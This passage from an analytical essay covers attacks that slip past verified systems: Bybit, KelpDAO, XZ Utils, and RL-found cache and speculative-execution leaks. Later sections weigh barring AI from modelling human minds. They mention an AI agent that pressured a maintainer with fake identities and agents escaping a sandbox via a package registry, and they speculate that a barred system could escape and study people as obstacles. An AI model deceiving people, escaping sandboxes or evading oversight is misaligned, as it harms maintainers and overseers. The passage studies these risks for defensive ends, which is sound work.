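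Ackee Blockchain Security's *Safe Smart Account Audit Summary* describes a flaw in version 1.4.1 and earlier that previous verification and audits had missed, but the flaw affected the creation of new wallets and was unrelated to Bybit.

Ledger Insights reports that Safe's own investigation found that the attackers had compromised the user interface but not the wallet contract. A theorem about which keys must sign would have remained true, since three of the right keys did sign. If a proof covered the version of the wallet that Bybit used, the theft was an escape, because anyone trusting that wallet with a billion dollars would also have to believe that its signers knew what they were signing.

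### Assuming that anyone will approve anything

Perhaps the defender can extend the worst-case assumption from software to people, and assume that anyone might approve anything. The defender then wouldn't need psychology here either.

Suppose a museum keeps its funds in a wallet with five signers, and any three of them can approve a payment. The defender assumes that up to two signers will sign whatever an attacker wants. Every payment then has at least 3 − 2 = 1 signature from someone who knowingly and honestly agreed to it. This holds whether the other two took a bribe, gave in to a threat or believed a false story, so nobody has to judge which signer is most gullible. The museum can also still pay its bills if two signers fall ill.

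However, the defender can assume that at most two signers might approve anything. If any three might do so at the same time, they might approve a payment that empties the wallet, and no theorem about the signing rule can exclude that. The worst-case assumption therefore depends on the easily overlooked claim that an attacker won't get three bad signatures. This is plausible if the attacker has to win over each person separately.

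Suppose all five prepare and check payments on the same website. An attacker alters the website so that it shows each of them a payment of 2,000 euros to a picture restorer, while their devices receive a transaction that gives the attacker control of the wallet. The devices display only a code that nobody can read. All five signers are honest and would refuse a bribe, but they all sign. Requiring five signatures instead of three would not prevent this.

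The defender can fix the argument by counting the things an attacker has to corrupt instead of the people. Suppose three of five signers must approve. If each signer uses a different website, the attacker has to falsify three websites. If all five use the same website, the attacker has to falsify only that one. If two signers share one website, two share another and the fifth uses a third, the attacker has to falsify two. With a complete diagram of what each approval depends on, the defender can still use a worst-case assumption without predicting how the signers will behave.

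The worst-case assumption, that people will approve anything, makes some good safeguards look worthless. Rivas and colleagues recommend hardware wallets that display the contents of a transaction, which would let each signer check it on a second screen that a falsified website can't change. This helps only if signers read the display. A defender who assumes that they will approve anything must also assume that they won't read it, and so can't count it as protection.

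Such a defender has to rely on rules that a machine enforces. For Bybit, Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet contract that can make ordinary transfers but not delegatecalls to arbitrary contracts, and a service that checks every transaction against a fixed policy. The simpler contract would have prevented this attack, whatever the signers believed. But a falsified website could still have tricked them into making an ordinary transfer to the wrong address. To prevent that, the museum could allow payments only to addresses on an approved list. It would then have to decide who can add a new picture restorer to the list, and those people might also approve anything. If nobody could change the list, the museum could never pay anyone new.

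### KelpDAO's single verifier

The signer that failed in the KelpDAO theft was a group of servers. On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO, which issues the token to users who deposit ether. Because rsETH also circulates on other blockchains, a contract on Ethereum holds tokens in reserve and releases some when it receives a message that the same number has left another blockchain.

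Blockchains can't read one another, so somebody has to confirm that messages between them are true. KelpDAO used a messaging system called LayerZero, which lets each customer choose one or more verifiers. A verifier is a service that reads one blockchain and signs statements about it for another. KelpDAO had chosen a single verifier, run by the company LayerZero Labs.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says that the contract did exactly what its designers intended, and that the attacker needed to compromise only one signer off the blockchain. The first claim has held up, but the second needs more detail. LayerZero's investigation (2026), published a month later, found no evidence that anyone had stolen the verifier's keys. The verifier had signed a false statement because it was reading false data.

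According to that investigation, the attacker tricked a LayerZero Labs developer on 6 March into copying a malicious code repository. The repository's name contained the word "candidate", which suggests a fake job test, though LayerZero doesn't say so. As at Safe, the malware gave the attacker the developer's session keys. The attacker used them to reach the servers that supplied the verifier with data from other blockchains, and altered two of these servers in memory so that they sent false data to the verifier but correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools. On 18 April the attacker flooded the outside data providers with traffic. The verifier automatically switched to the two altered servers and confirmed a transfer that had never happened. The contract released the tokens 65 minutes after the flooding began.

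Like Bybit, LayerZero's verifier required more than one signature. Each server in a committee read the source blockchain and signed separately, and a contract checked that enough of them had signed. But by the time of the theft, all the servers were getting their data from the same two altered machines. The verifier also waited for a certain number of blocks to follow a transfer before signing, but this didn't help because the attacker had invented the whole event.

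Finding the weakness took no psychological knowledge. KelpDAO's settings showed that one verifier was enough to approve a message, and someone who asked what would happen if that verifier failed would have seen the consequences immediately. In Runtime Verification's description of this analysis, an engineer puts the verifier into a formal model, supposes that an attacker controls it, and finds that the attacker can forge a message that releases the entire reserve, which the article puts at $1.07 billion. The article ends by offering the company's services, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

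The attacker used psychological knowledge to reach the servers through a developer, but a flaw in the servers' software or a dishonest employee could have provided the same access. The defence would have been the same in each case, a second verifier with its own sources of data. KelpDAO is therefore a poor example of an attack that could be predicted only with psychological knowledge. Predicting it required knowledge of payoffs, since a billion dollars behind one verifier is an obvious target.

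The case also shows how much a classification can depend on when it is made. Neither Runtime Verification's article of 20 April nor LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, mentions a deceived developer. Anyone who relied on them in April would have recorded an attack on servers that involved no deception of people.

KelpDAO had paid for audits of its contracts, but an audit looks for mistakes without proving that there are none. Nobody appears to have published a proof about this bridge, so the theft doesn't count as an escape. The audits missed the problem because they did not examine the number of verifiers, and a proof of the contract alone would probably have missed it for the same reason. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* calls this the difference between code risk and operational risk.

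### The helpful volunteer at XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, depended on psychological knowledge for more than two years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained the project. The following year several other accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should let someone else help run it. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that he had been having mental health problems. He gradually gave Jia Tan the power to merge code and publish releases.

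In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor, which let the holder of a particular key run commands on certain Linux servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor on a security mailing list on 29 March, before most Linux systems had received the new version.

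XZ Utils was not formally verified, so this attack wasn't an escape either. Verifying the public source code might not have stopped it, because part of the backdoor was in a build file that Jia Tan put in the published package but not in the public repository. A proof about the repository would have covered a different program from the one in the package.

Anyone could have seen that someone who could publish releases could publish a backdoor. The attack was difficult to build because whoever was behind it had to recognise that Collin was tired, do enough good work to earn his trust, and pressure him without making him suspicious. An analyst might have expected someone to try this on some open-source project, but predicting that it would be this one would have required knowing how Collin was coping.

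The worst-case defence is to let no maintainer publish anything alone, but XZ Utils had only one maintainer, who was overworked, and the obvious person to become the second was Jia Tan. Adding more accounts might not have helped, because the complaining accounts may well have belonged to the same people as Jia Tan's. A rule requiring approval from three of five accounts gives no protection if one attacker controls three of them, and a list of accounts doesn't show who controls each. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a similar attempt by an AI agent during a security test. The agent used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer into approving malicious code, which the maintainer rejected.

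### Whether a shared failure is visible in the design

The worst-case method works only if the defender knows what the signers have in common. Some of this is visible in the design. Bybit's signers all used Safe's website, and the members of LayerZero's committee all read from the same pool of servers. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) argues that a design-stage analysis might have shown Bybit that an attacker could tamper with the signing interface and that its devices didn't display enough to reveal the tampering.

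That article is also a useful test of the method, because it appeared four days after the theft, before the investigators had reported. It correctly identified the two weaknesses, a falsified interface and unreadable devices. But the first missing protection it listed was security for the signers' own computers, and the next day The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported Sygnia's finding that the attackers had gone through Safe. If someone had followed only that first recommendation, the five secured laptops would still have loaded the altered website. The general idea was right, but the diagram also needed to include the staff of Safe, a separate company.

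LayerZero's repairs are meant to remove shared causes of failure from the design. Its verifier now needs agreement between several data sources, which must differ in who provides them, where they run and which country or region they are in. The company is also writing a second version of the software that reads the blockchains, and plans to require both versions to agree. LayerZero refuses to act as anyone's only verifier.

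People don't always get rid of a shared failure they can see. KelpDAO had once required two verifiers but cut the number to one. In its first statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). KelpDAO later claimed that the setup had come up for review at eight meetings over about two and a half years and that LayerZero staff had approved it, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed*. LayerZero eventually conceded that it should not have let its verifier act alone for such large sums. Whoever is right about the meetings, people at both companies could see that there was only one verifier.

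Other shared failures come from people's habits and won't appear on a diagram. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* mentions that about three and a half years earlier, a signer on a LayerZero shared wallet had used the company's hardware wallet for a personal trade. Officially, that device had a single purpose. In the museum, the third signer may approve a payment without reading it because two colleagues already approved it, so an attacker needs to deceive only those two. Or all five may do whatever the director asks in a message, so an attacker needs only to imitate the director.

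The same story can also work on several people who share no equipment. Runtime Verification mentions a $285 million theft from Drift Protocol in early April 2026, which followed a campaign of several weeks to deceive the people who controlled its shared wallet. A defender can give signers separate computers, websites and offices, but it is harder to ensure that the same deception won't work on all of them.

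A strict worst-case defender could treat every possible link between signers as real. The defender would then assume that the museum's director can get all five signatures, and would choose some signers from outside the museum. But the defender would also have to assume that the outsiders might trust the director, which they probably would if they had agreed to help. The defender needs to know something about these people to decide when to stop adding such assumptions.

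This knowledge can be fairly crude. Suppose each of the museum's signers wrongly approves one in ten fraudulent payments. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five approve the same one is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about one in 117. But if a payment that fools one of them fools them all, the chance is one in ten. Testing the signers one at a time would give the same result in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the museum would have to send all five the same fake payments and count how often three or more of them signed, which it could do without knowing why they signed. The count would apply only to forgeries as good as the museum's own, and an attacker who controls the website can make better ones.

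## What an AI system barred from modelling human minds could supply

A museum can count how many of its signers approve a forged payment and learn something useful about them without knowing how any of them thinks. An AI system could use the same count even if its developers had barred it from modelling human minds. How much of the other work it could do depends on exactly what its developers forbid and whether they can enforce it.

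### Why developers might want a ban

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, described one version of the idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine its internal computations, to make sure it isn't modelling anything else. The hope is that a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people. For a fuller case, Hubinger refers readers to "Thoughts on Human Models", an essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant.

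One argument for a ban is that it would help people judge a system's work. Suppose the owner of the coin shop asks an AI system to review the payment terminal's security and must decide whether to trust the review. If the system knows about terminals but nothing about shop owners, a convincing review is probably sound. If it also knows what shop owners like to read, it might write a reassuring review that leaves out the overheating problem, so the owner's approval is weaker evidence that the review is sound.

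Another argument for the ban is that it would make any sign of a human model a warning that transparency tools could look for. It may be feasible to notice that a system built to reason about circuits has started modelling people, but it is much harder to tell whether a system that models people all day is trying to help or manipulate them. This seems the better argument, because it would work with fairly crude tools.

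Critics reply that a system needs to know a lot about what people want to be useful. They also point out that people teach systems to reason partly by giving examples and commenting on the systems' reasoning, which inevitably passes on information about people. A system that had to learn to reason without this help might reason in ways nobody can follow, so the ban could make its reasoning harder to oversee while making another kind of oversight easier.

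Hubinger raises several problems himself. A system that never thinks about anything outside its sandbox could still build another system that does. The most capable STEM AIs would probably have goals that conflict with people's, unless something in their training prevented it. Such a system also couldn't help align other AI systems with human wishes, since that requires thinking about humans, so it might speed up technology without making AI safer.

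*Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* takes nearly the opposite position. It assumes that an AI would need to be able to do scientific and technical research to become an existential danger, and it sets aside systems that are superhuman only at manipulating people. It considers only systems that try to learn human preferences and act on them. If this view of the danger is right, a ban on human models leaves the most dangerous ability in place and removes the knowledge that might make it safe.

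An AI system barred from modelling human minds is better suited to looking for escapes than to most jobs. Its developers can state the task exactly, as making the security property P false, and a machine can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so the system doesn't have to learn what people consider a good answer. Looking for escapes is also safety work, because the verified system under test might be isolating another AI.

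### Three versions of the ban

"No modelling of human minds" could mean at least three things:

- Under a strict ban, the system may not model anything that pursues a goal, whether a person, a company or a trading program.
- Under an economic ban, it may model participants who maximise a payoff, but it may not reason about psychology or learn from human writing.
- Under a statistical ban, it still may not reason about psychology, but people may give it measured facts about human behaviour, such as the share of forged payments that signers approve.

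Even the strict ban allows the system to assume a worst-case attacker, because "the attacker may do anything" only means that the property must hold for every possible input. The ban also allows the system to search for something, because it forbids only modelling goal-seekers, so the system may be one itself. Whether it is wise to allow this is a separate question.

The case for using a barred system to find escapes has four premises:

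1. A system can discover failures of physical assumptions without modelling anyone.
2. It can calculate economic failures from rules and prices.
3. Failures that go through people take psychological knowledge, but worst-case assumptions can replace some of it.
4. Developers can make the ban hold in practice.

### Finding hardware flaws by trial and reward

The premise about physical assumptions has the most evidence. Reliability researchers found Rowhammer without thinking about attackers, and ALVIE and Revizor found leaks in processors by comparing a chip's behaviour with what a model allowed. More recent programs also learn where to look for leaks.

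*AutoCAT* (2022) reports that human experts had until then found most cache-timing attacks, and that the work was slow. AutoCAT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn rewards. The agent has to guess which secret address a victim program reads. According to *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025), the agent can time a read of a memory location, flush a line from the cache, let the victim run, or make its guess. Each action carries a small penalty, and a correct guess earns a large reward.

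Suppose the victim reads either address A or address B, each action deducts 1 point, and a correct guess scores 100. An agent that guesses immediately is right half the time and averages 50 − 1 = 49 points. A better agent flushes A, lets the victim run, times a read of A, and guesses. If the read is fast, the victim must have put A back in the cache. This agent is always right and scores 100 − 4 = 96 points. It has rediscovered a standard attack without being trained on any information about who might want the secret. The method works whatever the cache's internal structure, as long as someone defines the actions and observations.

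AutoCAT's agent looks for a way to exploit a kind of leak that people already understood. Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, come closer to discovery. Their agent worked on two real Intel processors, without access to the designs, and built sequences of up to ten instructions. On the older processor it could choose from 12,598 instructions, which makes about 10⁴¹ possible sequences of ten, so trying them all was out of the question. Its reward was roughly

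(wasted speculative work + bytes leaked) ÷ number of instructions.

The first term counts work the processor started and then threw away. It gives the agent something to learn from on the many attempts that leak nothing. The agent lost 10 points when a sequence crashed with an exception.

The test for leaked bytes adds a comparison after the agent's sequence, then a conditional jump over some code that writes known bytes into the cache. The researchers ran this once with "jump if equal" and once with "jump if not equal". Whatever the result of the comparison, one of the two versions must skip the code. If the bytes turn up in the cache both times, the processor has run code that it should have skipped. The researchers then inserted an instruction that blocks speculation and checked that the leak went away.

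The longest training runs took four and a half days on one processor and ten and a half on the other. Tol and colleagues identified eight classes of speculative behaviour that, as far as they know, nobody had documented. One involves SERIALIZE, an instruction that Intel's manual describes as making the processor finish all earlier work before it fetches anything more. SERIALIZE didn't always stop speculation when it was repeated alongside certain other instructions. Any security proof that treated it as a reliable barrier would have relied on a false assumption.

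The researchers had planted the leaked bytes, so nobody's secret was stolen in this test. People also did part of the discovery by going through the highest-scoring sequences by hand, cutting them down to the instructions that mattered, and working out the causes.

One objection is that a hardware flaw becomes an attack only when somebody decides how to use it, and knowing what is worth corrupting seems to be knowledge of what attackers want.

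An analyst can tell from the theorem and the processor manual that page tables are worth corrupting, and a system can work this out mechanically. It flips one stored bit in the model and checks whether the property P still holds. A machine with 8 gigabytes of memory has about 69 billion bits, which is a lot to check one at a time, but a prover can handle all the bits of a photograph together because they don't appear in the proof. The system can therefore list the bits worth corrupting without knowing that anyone would want to corrupt them.

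This works only as well as P does. If the specification leaves out confidentiality, as the login manager's did, the system will rate a bit that guards a password no higher than a bit in a photograph. The people who wrote the specification supplied the notion of value, as Tol and colleagues did when they decided to reward leaked bytes.

### Negating the seL4 list

A system could also start from the assumptions themselves, negating each one and then asking what physical process could make the negation true. Asking only about physical processes keeps the search away from people.

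Take the assumption that memory cells change only when written. In full, it is

for every cell x and every moment t, if nothing writes to x at t, then x keeps its value.

The negation is

there is a cell x and a moment t such that nothing writes to x at t, yet x changes.

This is more useful than the original because it describes an event to look for. A cell stores its value as an electric charge, so the next step is to list what can move charge. Charge leaks away over time, and faster when the chip is hot. A particle from space, a dip in the power supply or a changing voltage on a nearby wire can also disturb it. The system then identifies which of these an attacker can cause. A program can't produce cosmic rays, but it can make the voltage on a nearby wire rise and fall by reading the adjacent row.

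That is Rowhammer, but the procedure doesn't discover it, because anyone who writes such a list today has already heard of it. Before 2014, an entry about nearby wires would have been one of many, and somebody would still have had to measure how much hammering it takes to flip a bit, so the output is best seen as a list of experiments.

Applied to all seven entries on seL4's list, the procedure gives mixed results.

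| What seL4 assumes | Negation | Physical processes to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | Some line does the wrong thing | None needed; this is a search for coding errors |
| The hardware works correctly | Some component departs from the model | Heat, voltage, radiation, disturbance between neighbouring parts, tampering |
| Caches and address translations don't affect the kernel's behaviour | The kernel acts on an outdated entry | An entry that outlives the data it was copied from |
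| The boot code sets up the kernel correctly | The kernel starts in a wrong state | A fault during start-up that skips an instruction |
| The kernel's own memory accesses behave normally | An access goes somewhere unexpected | A flipped bit in the translation of an address |
| Devices with direct memory access are absent or behave | A device overwrites the kernel | A device that takes over the memory bus |
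| The model includes every channel for information | Something outside the model depends on a secret | Running time, power use, radio emissions, heat, sound |

The assumption about hardware is too general to negate usefully, so the system has to split it into statements about specifics such as cells, comparisons and clocks. Most of the difficulty is in judging how finely to split it.

The entry on boot code rests on both a mathematical assumption and a physical one, and a proof would remove only the first. seL4's developers have already proved an earlier version of that code correct, down to a detailed specification. If they did the same for the current version, the entry would come off the list, but a fault that makes the processor skip one of the verified instructions would still leave the kernel in a bad state.

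The table omits a failure that device drivers can cause. Under seL4's proofs, ordinary drivers can run as untrusted programs because they can't break the kernel's security. But the developers warn that on some architectures, a driver can halt the whole system by writing to a device's read-only register. They recommend verifying such drivers or putting a verified component between the driver and the device. An AI system that negated only the assumption "devices don't overwrite the kernel" would miss this failure, because nothing gets overwritten.

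The last row is unusual because the developers already say that its assumption is false. The procedure at least replaces their general statement with five things to measure.

The system can't find an assumption that nobody wrote down. For example, the seL4 model had no variable for the marker that Anna Lyons found in the ARM processor, so there was no statement about it to negate. Negating "the model includes every channel" gives "there is a channel the model doesn't include", which was true but would not have led anyone to that marker. The virtual-memory entry has the same weakness, because negating it gives only "some condition is missing".

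A partial remedy is to compare the machine's behaviour with the model's instead of reading the list of assumptions. If they differ, some assumption has failed, whether or not anyone wrote it down. ALVIE, Revizor and μRL could find unlisted problems this way, but only within the limits of what people had chosen to measure.

A system that knew a lot of physics might go further by starting from the device. It could check, for every pair of parts, whether one can affect the other by heat, voltage, radiation or vibration. A device with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and an engineer would get bored long before the end and skip pairs that seemed unlikely to interact. This is perhaps the most attractive use of a barred system, though speculative. Checking pairs would miss effects that need three parts at once, and the answers would depend on how accurate the system's physics was.

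### Prices and other people's reactions

The premise about economic failures holds well for attacks completed in a single transaction. Even under a strict ban on modelling human minds, an AI system could search for profit, because the highest balance that any sequence of actions can produce is a fact about the contract.

It holds less well when other people have time to react. Suppose the pool again holds 1,000 tokens and 100,000 dollars, but the lender now uses the average price over ten minutes, so a flash loan is no use. An attacker with 100,000 dollars of his own buys 500 tokens, which raises the price from 100 dollars to 400, and waits. If nobody reacts, he can then borrow 150,000 dollars against the tokens and end up 50,000 dollars ahead.

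But tokens still cost 100 dollars elsewhere, so other traders will sell theirs to the pool until its price is back to 100. By then they will have sold 500 tokens and collected the attacker's 100,000 dollars. He is left with 500 tokens worth 50,000 dollars, a loss of 50,000.

A system under a strict ban can calculate both outcomes, but it can't tell which to expect, because that depends on what the other traders are trying to do. A system under an economic ban can assume that they want money too, and predict the loss. Machines can learn to anticipate opponents in this way by playing against each other. Cui and colleagues (2023), in *MACTA*, trained cache attackers and detectors together, so that each side adapted to the other. The attackers evaded an advanced detector that they had not met in training at an average rate of up to 99%. The detectors were programs, so this is evidence about anticipating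 an opponent with a known payoff, not about anticipating people.

A lender willing to assume the worst doesn't need the prediction. A system under a strict ban would report the possible gain of 50,000 dollars, and the lender could lower its limit. This approach doesn't help with MakerDAO's auctions, which needed rival bidders, because a system under that ban has no basis for predicting any. Under an economic ban, the system could have predicted that all four keepers would bid, since bidding was profitable. In March 2020 that prediction would have been wrong because two of them couldn't bid.

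Another difficulty with the economic ban is that a price is already a measured fact about people. A token costs 100 dollars because somebody will pay that much for it. A ban on every number that reflects what people want would exclude prices too, and the system could then calculate nothing about markets. Allowing prices seems sensible, because the system can use them without knowing why people want the token. But the line between the economic and the statistical ban then depends on which numbers the developers allow.

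### What a barred system makes of a signer

The three bans give noticeably different results for the museum's wallet, where any three of five signers can approve a payment.

Under a strict ban, the AI system can model a signer only as a part that sometimes outputs a signature. It can apply the worst-case method to such parts and, given a diagram of the equipment, find the website that all five signers share. It can't give a reason to believe that only two signers will fail at once.

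Under an economic ban, the system can treat the signers as people who want money. If the wallet holds a million euros and each signer would take a bribe of 200,000, bribing three of them costs an attacker 600,000 and leaves 400,000. The attack is profitable as long as each bribe is below a third of the fund. The system can therefore identify bribery as a specific attack, whereas under the strict ban it could only allow for bad signatures in general. But it would not predict what happened at Bybit, because those signers gained nothing by approving the transaction that caused the loss, and people who maximise their payoffs would have had no reason to approve it.

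A statistical ban lets the museum pass on the results of its tests. Suppose it sent the signers 100 forged payments. Each signer approved ten of them, and four of these ten fooled all five signers at once. The system can treat the four as shared failures and the rest as independent mistakes. If each signer's overall rate is 10%, the rate of independent mistakes r satisfies

0.04 + 0.96r = 0.10,

which gives r = 0.0625. The chance that at least three signers approve a forged payment then comes to about 4.2%.

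The system can now give useful advice on remedies without knowing what a signer is. Requiring four signatures instead of three would lower the chance only to about 4.0%, because a forgery that fools every signer gets however many signatures are required. Removing whatever caused the shared failures would lower it to about 0.2%.

However, the museum measured those rates with its own forgeries. If it had forged invoices from a picture restorer, the rates would not help much to predict what the signers would do after a phone call from somebody claiming to be the director's doctor. It takes psychological knowledge to think of that call, or to know that it is more dangerous than the invoices. The museum could test the call too, but only after a person had invented it.

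The assumption that a signer knows what she is signing is false if her screen shows a payment other than the one she is signing, and a system barred from modelling human minds could find that possibility by examining how the picture reaches the screen. The same method doesn't help with a signer who sees the correct payment and doesn't read it. Her brain is physical too, but nobody can predict from physics that she will be in a hurry on Friday afternoon.

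### Whether the ban would hold

The premise that developers can enforce a ban is the weakest of the four, for reasons that begin with the training data.

μRL is about as far from human affairs as an AI system can get, and it still had help from human writing. To describe an instruction sequence to the agent, Tol and colleagues turned it into a list of numbers with one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, which learn from large amounts of text. They also chose the twelve performance counters that the agent could see, guided partly by earlier research on speculative execution. Strictly speaking, the embedding model breaks the rule against human writing in the economic ban.

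Other data carry more information about human minds. Compiling source code can remove its comments and names, but the compiled version still shows which checks programmers tend to forget, and knowing what people overlook is psychological knowledge. Prices cluster around round numbers, and trading rises and falls with waking hours. A history of attacks shows how long thieves took to notice each opportunity.

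The reply is that a trace of human behaviour isn't the same as a usable model of it. A program that predicts the coin shop's busiest hour from the till records has learned something about people, but it couldn't talk the shop assistant into entering the override code. The ban is meant to prevent manipulation and make thoughts about people easy to spot, which doesn't require the system to know nothing about people. This reply seems right for small systems, but it gets weaker as systems become more capable, because they can work out more from the same traces.

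Developers could at least test the ban by asking the system to predict something it shouldn't know, such as which four-digit codes people choose most often. If it did much better than chance, the ban would have failed. If it did no better, this would show only that the system didn't know about codes or didn't reveal what it knew.

A system could also learn about human minds from developers' feedback, since a reward that depends on human approval gives it a reason to learn what humans approve of. This task can avoid that problem because a machine can count leaked bytes, measure a change in a balance or check a proof. The rewards for the AutoCAT and μRL agents did not depend on human approval. But this advantage disappears if people also mark the system's reasoning, as they might well want to with a more capable system.

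A capable system might also act on its own account. Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that any AI able to automate large scientific projects will be well described as acting to achieve goals. Success in such projects depends on outcomes, and the obstacles are new and varied. The paper also argues that current training methods would give such an AI goals its developers didn't intend. If people stood in the way of those goals, the AI would have reason to study them, as it would any other obstacle.

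In a discussion of the paper *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter addresses the central hope behind the ban more directly. The commenter thinks it is extremely hard to get an AI capable of science to optimise only within a narrow and safe domain, as a chess program does.

Looking for escapes can, admittedly, be more like playing chess than running a laboratory. AutoCAT has a fixed set of moves and an automatic score, and nobody worries that it will start modelling its programmers. But that narrowness also limits what it can find. A system that considered half a million pairs of parts and identified a physical effect no one had noticed would be doing something much closer to new science. The ban is therefore harder to believe in the more a system could add to what people can already do.

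The task makes this worse, because the ban depends partly on a sandbox that keeps the system away from information about people, and the system's job is to learn how sandboxes fail. It could escape through a hardware or software flaw without deceiving anybody, much as the OpenAI agents got out through a package registry. Once outside, it could read about human minds. Developers could reduce this risk by having it work only on models and on separate test machines that aren't copies of the hardware it runs on, but then it wouldn't be allowed to look for flaws in its own hardware.

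Nobody appears to have built a general AI system under any of the three bans and tested whether it can foresee escapes from verified systems. AutoCAT and μRL are narrow programs that people directed at a particular kind of leak. The language models that write exploits for smart contracts are more general, but they learned from human writing and so would break all three bans, or at least their spirit. The ratings below are therefore judgements about what each ban would allow, based on how these separate programs work.

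| Version of the ban | Logic, arithmetic and coding errors | Physical knowledge | Payoff knowledge | Psychological knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: no model of any goal-seeker | Supplied | Supplied, for effects somebody measures | Partly supplied: possible gains, but not other people's reactions | Missing |
| Economic: payoff maximisers only | Supplied | Supplied, for effects somebody measures | Supplied, if people provide prices | Missing |
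| Statistical: measured facts about people as well | Supplied | Supplied, for effects somebody measures | Supplied, and measured behaviour improves predictions | Partly supplied: rates for known tricks, but no new tricks |

Neither the Balancer attack nor most of the flaws in Sancus and its companion design required physical knowledge or knowledge of incentives, so an AI system barred from modelling human minds would be at no disadvantage in such cases.

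### Dividing the work

People would have to supply the knowledge that the ban keeps from the system. It is safer for them to wait until the system has made its own contribution, because explaining their worries first would tell it about people.

People give the system the property P, a diagram of the equipment, and a list of the quantities it may measure. The system returns every minimal set of parts whose failure would make P false, with the steps from failure to result, in a form that a machine can check. Humans appear in this list only as parts with names like "signer 3". For each entry that contains human parts, people then ask how somebody might cause those failures. Their answers never go back to the system under a strict or economic ban, and only the numbers go back under a statistical ban.

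From the code and the diagram, the system might have reported that three signatures could replace the code of Bybit's wallet and that all three signers relied on one website. People would then have asked who could change the website, and whether a stranger might talk one of them into running a program.

The lists could get long. Five signers make only ten groups of three, but a company where any two of 50 employees can approve a change has 1,225 pairs. Somebody has to decide which pairs to worry about, and the system can't help much because it treats them all alike. A human reviewer would pick out the two who share an office and always approve each other's work.

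The arrangement also handles some mixed attacks badly. Suppose a timing leak in the museum's computer reveals the director's travel dates. P covers only money and passwords, so the system finds that P still holds and leaves the leak off the list. A caller who knew that the director was on a plane until six o'clock could ring a signer at five with an urgent request, when nobody could check it with the director. The system would have listed the leak only if the people who wrote P had realised that travel dates were worth protecting.
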